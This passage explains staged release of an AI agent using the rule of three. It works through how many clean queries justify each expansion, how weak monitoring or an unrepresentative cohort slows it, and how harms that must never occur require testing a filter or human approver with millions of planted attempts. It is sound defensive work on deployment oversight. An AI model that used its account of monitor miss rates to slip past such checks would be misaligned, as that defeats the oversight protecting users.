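Suppose the harm is an agent that misfiles documents, which the user can restore from a backup. The developer tolerates 30 cases, recognises every one and needs a week to react. After 2 million clean queries, the next stage can have 29 × 2 million/3, or about 19 million, queries a week. That allows 387,000 users, nearly 40 times the original cohort. If four weeks of this stage are clean, and nothing turns up during a further week of waiting, the developer can admit 15 million users. After another clean stage, the rule permits full release.

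Weaker evidence slows the expansion. If monitoring catches only half the failures, n must be halved, and the second stage shrinks to 187,000 users. If the cohort's mix of uses differs so much from the public's that the bound could be 20 times higher, as with the software engineers who seldom asked about medicines, the second stage shrinks to 19,000 users even with perfect monitoring.

For a harm that must not happen at all, a halt is no help and the limit has to cover the whole stage. Nobody can guarantee an expected number of exactly zero while the failure remains possible, so the developer must choose a small figure, such as 0.01. The largest acceptable stage is then

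N = 0.01 × n/3 = n/300

After 2 million clean queries, this allows 6,667 more, enough for 133 users for one week. The four-week trial would have required 600 million clean queries beforehand. The developer would need 1.5 trillion to justify the first week of full release, which is as many as the public sends in almost six years.

No ladder can satisfy this rule, so the developer has to make the harm less likely in some other way and test that safeguard directly. At the trial's upper bound, there could be 7,500 dangerous attempts in the first week of full release. To keep the expected number of harms that week at 0.01, a separate safeguard, such as a filter or a person who must approve certain actions, would have to miss no more than one attempt in 750,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes 2.25 million planted attempts without a miss, which is feasible for an automated filter but not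 for a human reviewer. Keeping the expected number at 0.01 for a whole year would take 117 million planted attempts, all as hard to detect as the real ones. A developer who can't run such a test would have to remove the dangerous ability or withhold it from the public release.
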